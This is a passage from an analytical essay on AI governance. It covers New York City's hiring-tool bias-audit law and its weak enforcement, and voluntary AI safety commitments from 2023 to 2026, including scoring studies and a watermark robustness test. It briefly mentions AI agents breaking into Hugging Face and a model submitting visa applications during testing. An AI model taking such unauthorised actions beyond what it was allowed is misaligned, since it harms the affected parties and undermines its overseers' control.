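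The city had some good reasons for writing a weak law. It has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere, so it put the audit duty on employers, who often cannot see how the software works.

### The impact ratio

A bias audit reports an impact ratio for each group. This is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants that the tool selects, divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 male applicants and 39 of 150 female applicants. The selection rates are 30 and 26 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.26 ÷ 0.30 = 0.87.

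Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio.

Some tools give each applicant a score without selecting anyone. The department first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both methods can miss bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but their point is easy to check. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio between the groups is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, 2 per cent of the women get an interview against 18 per cent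 of the men, a ratio of 0.11.

### Few postings, and what their absence means

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each.

| Employers | Number | Bias audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
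| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample was mainly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice emailed afterwards.

A low count of published audits does not show that most employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term null compliance for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that the rules do not cover the one it has. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and hidden the result, or posted it where nobody would look. A notice that an outsider cannot find may have been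 sent by email. Only some of these are violations.

The compliance rate is unclear because we don't know how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, the 14 audits would mean that 70 per cent complied, but if 200 did, the figure would be 7 per cent. The count of 14 may also be too high, since one employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was outside the law.

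The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits, which shows that the students had missed some. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That employer changed its conduct, but whether its hiring there became fairer depends on whether the tools were more biased than the people who replaced them.

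### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent more than a year collecting every bias audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted an audit. They found a 2024 follow-up for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have ignored the yearly requirement, stopped using the tool or decided that the law no longer covered them.

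The audits look more worrying in one study than in the other, mostly because one counts impact ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 impact ratios, or 2.3 per cent, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can report 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 40 per cent of such audits would have at least one that did.

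Both studies may have seen a selection of audits with better results than usual. Auditors told other researchers that some clients paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Employers have good reason to hide a low ratio, because lawyers could use it in a discrimination case that would cost more than the city's fine. The threat of federal enforcement fell in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results, but applicants can still sue.

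Missing data is also a problem, because in 83 per cent of the audits some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 39 ÷ 200, or 19.5 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.65. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.48. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each audit that disclosed its missing applicants, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

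The rules also let an employer rely on data pooled from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit may include few or none of that employer's own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and 16 per cent of the reports did. At least one auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which will make a tool look fair regardless of how it treats real people.

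### The state auditors' report

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 had been "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

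DLA Piper describes the 32 as companies that had posted bias audits. If so, they had mostly accepted that the law covered them, and null compliance does not complicate the result as it does in the student study. But one company may account for several of the 17, so the figure does not show that more than half of the companies broke the law. Companies that post audits were also not typical of the city's employers. The comparison is much better evidence about the department than about employers. The department's staff had not used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

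The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, says the department received only two complaints in the two years. If applicants' calls failed to get through as often as the auditors' did, two complaints would represent about eight attempts, still very few for a city with more than four million jobs. The number is probably low mainly because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. Two complaints are about as likely if most employers obey the law as if most ignore it, so the count is almost useless for judging compliance.

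### Expressive laws and symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not say exactly what an employer had to do. (Murray Edelman, discussed earlier, studied how governments reassure the public.) Her 1992 article, based on a survey of 346 organisations, traced how they set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. These were visible signs of compliance, but managers could often go on hiring much as before. She thought this response was likely when a law was vague, dealt with procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. Local Law 144 meets all three conditions.

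In her book *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges then came to accept such offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to decide what the law meant. Something similar may have happened in New York, where the department reviewed 32 companies' documents and objected to one company's. Some auditors and software companies say that tools have "passed", though the law sets no pass mark.

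A government's expressive motive and a firm's symbolic compliance can occur separately. Council members may sincerely want fairer hiring and get only posted audit tables, while a law that its sponsors passed to win political credit may frighten a firm into dropping a biased tool. Null compliance is a third concept, which concerns what outsiders can know when a firm has posted nothing.

The bias audit that used random numbers is clearly symbolic compliance. Other audits are harder to classify, because an employer that tests its own applicants may learn something and quietly change how it uses the tool. Wright and colleagues think this is the law's most promising effect, since it makes employers measure results and ask whether they need the software at all. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that companies'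 work on responsible AI has become more professional, but that staff often lack training and organisational support. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so they are better evidence of what staff say about the work than of its effects. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to care more about substance than procedure, but they also think that firms build capacity when they expect regulation. If they are right, even a weakly enforced law could have had some effect before it came into force.

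### What the record says about motive

The council was probably not reacting to a sudden scandal when it passed the law. Laurie Cumbo, the sponsor, introduced the bill in early 2020, nearly two years before it passed, and it followed earlier efforts to make the city's own algorithms more open. The law sets no pass mark, but this is weak evidence of an expressive motive, because the council may have hoped that publicity would be enough. The lack of a public register of audits is harder to explain, because a register would have cost little, and without one neither the council nor anyone else can easily tell whether ratios are improving.

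Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told a council committee in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said that Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which left office weeks after the law passed, had provided no new resources for the law. She promised to continue an "education-first approach" to enforcement and noted that there had been few complaints.

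An agency head would be reluctant to admit a lack of expertise, so the admission is credible, but it also excused poor enforcement. Her criticism of de Blasio is less convincing because Eric Adams, who appointed her, had been mayor for more than three years by then and could have provided the money.

Holland tests for forbearance by asking whether the same authority enforces other laws more strictly. In August 2022 the department won a settlement of more than $20 million from the restaurant chain Chipotle over workers' schedules and sick leave, so it could take on a large employer. But Chipotle's workers knew their own schedules and could complain about them, while job applicants cannot see how an employer weighs a hiring tool's score. The difference in enforcement suggests that the department put little effort into Local Law 144, but it does not show whether the department was unwilling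 to enforce the law or did not know how.

The narrower rules look more like a compromise than a display. Mayuga said the department had tried to balance the needs of businesses with the rights of applicants. But anyone who cared only about publicity could have accepted the employers' changes just as easily, since the law kept its name and its reputation as the first of its kind.

### What changed in 2026

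The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and write down its procedures. These steps are cheap, but they still depend on applicants complaining. It also promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate". The interviews and demonstrations matter more, because an official who sees how a recruiter uses the scores can test the claim that the law does not apply. But even a diligent official would have to accept that claim from an employer that gave the score exactly the same weight as the interview. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that produces a score or ranking of applicants, however the employer says it uses the result.

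Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Mamdani has also given the department more money, staff and technical expertise, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. More money is better evidence of an instrumental motive than accepting recommendations, because the city could have spent it on something else. But it also pays for work on subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised prices. A first large penalty under Local Law 144, or a successful challenge to an employer that claimed the law didn't cover it, would be much stronger evidence.

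The council's response has been less promising. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The report is due three months after the study ends, but the law sets no end date for the study. In May Julie Won, a council member from Queens, proposed an office within the department to take complaints about AI. It would be another place to complain, but it could only recommend penalties and would not help applicants find out that a tool had scored them.

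Won told the *New York Post* that New Yorkers would not "get hustled by a computer". Such statements win legislators credit whether or not the bill passes. The older law still brings credit too. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) called it "first-in-the-nation".

Local Law 144 can survive weak evidence partly because it burdens the city and employers so little. The city spent almost nothing on enforcement for two years. Employers that dislike the law can adjust the weight they give a score or say the law does not apply, so they have little reason to campaign for repeal. Firms that sell bias audits have a reason to want it kept. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, and DCI had carried out the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick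 and colleagues found. The advice may well be right, but it would also bring DCI customers.

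## Voluntary commitments by AI companies to governments

New York's hiring law carries fines, though the city has rarely imposed them. Since 2023, governments have also collected AI safety promises that carry no penalty if companies break them. The government is still the sender because it wants something from the companies, but the companies have to agree to the terms and sometimes write them.

### Three rounds of promises

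On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had accepted eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised to test their models for dangers with help from outsiders, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI systems to help with problems such as cancer. The promises were to last until regulations covered largely the same issues.

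Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises are easier to check than most of the 2023 ones because they require a published document by a set date.

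On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "robust internal controls" on their models, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The one-page text contained no penalties or dates.

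The White House published dates for the commitments on 3 December. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

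### Why a government might settle for promises

Companies can make voluntary commitments faster than governments can pass and enforce laws. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came up with the idea for the AI accord while sitting next to each other at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Zuckerberg sent round a draft, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, and Trump signed it the following week. New York's hiring law took more than three years to go from bill to enforcement.

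A government may also lack the power to do more. In June 2026 Trump ordered a review of powerful models before release, but according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could decline to take part and the government could not block a launch. Only Congress can change that, and it has not agreed on a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls these commitments a stopgap for legislation but also reports that Trump opposes federal legislation, so his lack of power is partly his own choice.

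Learning before legislating is a better reason for voluntary commitments when a technology changes quickly. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn their steps into law over time. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. But a government that wanted to learn would ask for the auditors' reports, and none of the five dated promises requires a company to hand them over.

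The remaining reason to sign the accord is to be seen to act. It came five weeks before the midterm elections and two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day he signed it, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support "guardrails". The timing and the promise make the accord look expressive.

Later steps fit an instrumental motive better. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the administration's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to new information about a risk, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Officials set the December dates when the elections were over and the signing had already brought its publicity. They may have wanted results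 by then, but the steps they scheduled are easy to announce, which also fits an expressive motive.

Companies have their own reasons for signing. A promise may prevent a law from being passed, and breaking it has milder consequences than breaking a law. Meta signed voluntary commitments in 2023 and in Seoul, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with a binding law. Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. That may be right, but the code also differs from the promises Meta had signed because it has legal consequences.

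### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on it, giving credit only for public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that promise, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

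The 11 companies that scored zero on this promise may still have protected their models. A company has strong commercial reasons to protect its weights and good reasons not to describe its defences, because the description would help a thief. Some signatories, such as Palantir, mainly build on other developers' models and may have had few weights of their own to protect. A zero shows that the public cannot check whether a company kept the promise, but it is little evidence of how well the company protected its weights.

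The opposite error is possible for promises that a company can keep by publishing documents. If one company tests a model for months and publishes a paragraph about it, while another tests for a weekend and publishes forty pages, a score based on disclosure will rate the second company higher.

The scores also have no baseline. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4, and published a long account of its risks, in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such things. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent therefore includes work that it would probably have done anyway. To estimate what the promises changed, Wang and colleagues would have needed scores from before July 2023, and preferably scores for companies that never signed.

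Even so, the average of 52 per cent is informative. Publishing evidence was the easiest part of keeping these promises to the White House, yet a typical signatory could document only about half of them.

### Scoring the Seoul promises

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, which means that much of what the criteria require was missing from all the frameworks.

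The criteria are stricter than the Seoul promises, so a score of 35 per cent does not mean that a company kept about a third of its promises. The specific gaps matter more than the score. Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally did not state numerically how much risk they would tolerate, or say at what level of capability they would pause development. Both gaps concern the most demanding Seoul promise, to stop if a risk passed a threshold. If a company never states its threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has crossed it.

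Again, these scores measure only what the documents say. A company with a vague framework may have a cautious chief executive, and a company with a precise framework may ignore it when a competitor is about to release a better model.

### When visible compliance is cheaper than safety

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use an economic model to explain why companies might publish a great deal about safety and still do too little to prevent harm. In the model, a company that sells an AI system first chooses how open the system will be to inspection and how much to spend on making harm less likely. Customers buy only if the system meets a fixed minimum of openness, such as supplying the documents that a purchasing rule requires, and then decide how closely to monitor it. If the system causes harm, the company pays a penalty only when someone has evidence.

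The company meets the floor exactly. More openness would cost money and create evidence against it. Its mitigation follows the formula

e = (λF ÷ k) × (H + Δ)

Here e is the amount of mitigation, k is the cost of mitigation and λF is the size of the penalty. H is the exposure from the floor and from customers' monitoring, and Δ is the exposure that independent auditors add. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the company meets the floor but mitigates less than would be best for society.

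In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent without mitigation, and the best outcome for society is to remove it completely. Customers who would find it very expensive to switch suppliers monitor little, because they could do little about what they found. The company then reduces the chance of harm only to 37 per cent. If switching is cheaper, customers monitor more and the chance falls to 27 per cent. With strong independent audits as well, it falls to zero. The formula implies that audits less than half as strong (Δ = 0.42 instead of 1) would also remove the harm, even if customers could not switch at all.

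This seems to favour the 2026 accord, whose main novelty is the outside auditor, but the value of audits depends on the penalty, which multiplies everything else in the formula. If the penalty is a quarter as large, the same strong audits leave the chance of harm at 27 per cent. If it is zero, the company does not mitigate at all, whatever the auditors find.

The accord has no penalty of its own, but a company that breaks it may lose customers or face lawsuits, like the one a group of lawyers filed after the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public, which could include falsely claiming to have kept a promise. Duball noted that Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

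Burnat and Davidson chose their numbers to illustrate the argument and did not test it on data. They regard the findings of Wang and colleagues as consistent with the model, but the two match only loosely. The company in the model always meets the visible floor, whereas many signatories of the 2023 promises fell far short of it. The likely reason is that customers in the model refuse to buy from a company below the floor, while nobody refused to buy from a company that had published too little to meet its promises to the White House. On this reading, the 2023 promises were too weak to produce even proxy compliance.

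### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise AI-generated material. In 2023 the companies promised that people would be able to recognise AI-generated audio and images through watermarks, "robust" records of a file's origin, or both. Outsiders can test watermarks, so this promise is a good case for comparing the visible part of a commitment with its substance.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, made five watermarked outputs of each kind, using Google's watermark for text and Meta's for the rest. They then altered each output in two ordinary ways, such as changing a recording's playback speed or compressing an image.

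| Watermarked material | Detected before changes | Detected after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The test is small, and it used openly available systems because the companies' own products do not reveal their detection scores. But the loss of nine of ten audio marks is unlikely to be luck. The image and video results show that a mark can survive ordinary handling, so technical difficulty is not always an excuse. The 2023 promise did not cover text.

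A company could announce the audio watermark and claim to have kept its promise, because nobody had defined "robust". An announcement takes little effort and improves a company's reputation. Nemecek and colleagues explain why a mark that outsiders can check puts a greater burden on the company. If anyone can use the detector, forgers can keep editing a file until the mark disappears. If access is restricted, the company has to run a secure service. Users may also prefer a competitor that leaves its output unmarked.

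OpenAI developed a watermark for text but withheld it. The watermark it introduced in 2026 applies only in the European Union unless a user opts in, and outsiders have to apply for access to the detector. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated material, while the United States has no such law. OpenAI therefore did more where the law required it, which is better evidence of the limits of promises than any score.

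### What promises can lead to

Supporters of voluntary commitments can accept all this and still argue that promises prepare the way for rules. In their view, promises set norms, give legislators tested wording and let critics show that a company has broken a promise. The Seoul promises provide evidence for each claim.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks when the companies met in Seoul. The number rose to twelve, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. The dates would probably have been more spread out if the companies had been moving towards frameworks anyway, so the deadline seems to have led them at least to publish documents.

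Legislators then used the idea of a published safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's code of practice asks for a similar document. In 2025, legislators could point out that the companies had already publicly agreed to frameworks, which made it harder for the companies to call the requirement impossible. California might have passed the law even without the companies' promises, because its governor had been under pressure to act since vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in 2024.

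Promises also gave critics an agreed standard to hold companies to. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework, which it promised to replace within three months. Campaigners publicised the missed deadline, and the final version appeared that August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report and published one only weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Neither company faced a penalty, but the delays would have attracted less notice without the promises.

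The evidence that promises make law more likely overall is weaker. In October 2023, Biden followed that year's promises with an executive order that cited watermarking, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration is using promises while opposing federal legislation. A signatory can tell Congress that a law is unnecessary because the industry is policing itself. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" on the day of the accord.

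### Testing the 2026 accord

Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged in the accord. Anyone who wants to know whether the accord changes conduct should choose the indicators before the first deadline. Otherwise, people will mistake six press releases on 31 December for evidence of success.

| Promise | How a company could keep it without changing | Evidence that conduct changed |
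|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Rename an existing team | The team's objection delays a release |
| Outside auditor | Let the company choose what the auditor sees | The auditor publishes a failure, and the company fixes it |
| Plan for technical controls | Publish work already under way | The company meets the plan's dates or explains why not |
| Minimum standards | Write down current practice | One of the company's own models fails the standard |
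| Board committee | Hold one meeting | The committee overrules the chief executive |

A delayed release counts only if documents connect it to the new team or auditor, because OpenAI had already halted a model's rollout on 28 September, the day before the accord. The safety team's role matters because security concerns among OpenAI's staff went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball cites.

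Meeting the December deadline would be only weak evidence that the accord is changing companies' conduct, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the chance that all six companies hire auditors on time is 95 per cent if the accord is changing conduct and 85 per cent if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so seeing all six do so would move an investigator from even odds to about 53 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of an audit finding delaying a release within the next year is 30 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. Such a delay would raise the probability to about 92 per cent. A year without one would lower it only to about 45 per cent, since even a working accord might not produce a public delay so soon.

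The number of incidents is a poor indicator of whether the accord is working, because better monitoring will find more of them. Two more useful things to record would be who discovered each incident and how long the company took to tell the authorities. If the accord is working, companies should find a growing share of incidents themselves and report them sooner. The task force could ask now for the same records from before the accord, which are needed for comparison.

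Microsoft and Amazon could serve as a rough comparison group, because their leaders attended the lunch on 29 September but the companies did not sign the accord. If the six signatories allow auditors much deeper access than those two by the end of 2027, the accord is a plausible cause. If all eight allow similarly deep access, the cause is unclear, because the accord may have set a norm for the whole industry or something else, such as the threat of lawsuits, may have influenced every company. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a company that fears such claims has its own reason to hire an auditor.

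The two companies that chose not to sign are a very small group. Microsoft does not object to pledges in general. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft has signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that a British foundation drafted after companies met King Charles III. Microsoft may have stayed out of the accord because hiring an outside auditor costs more than endorsing a principle, in which case the other six signatures mean slightly more. It may equally have disliked a text that a competitor had written.
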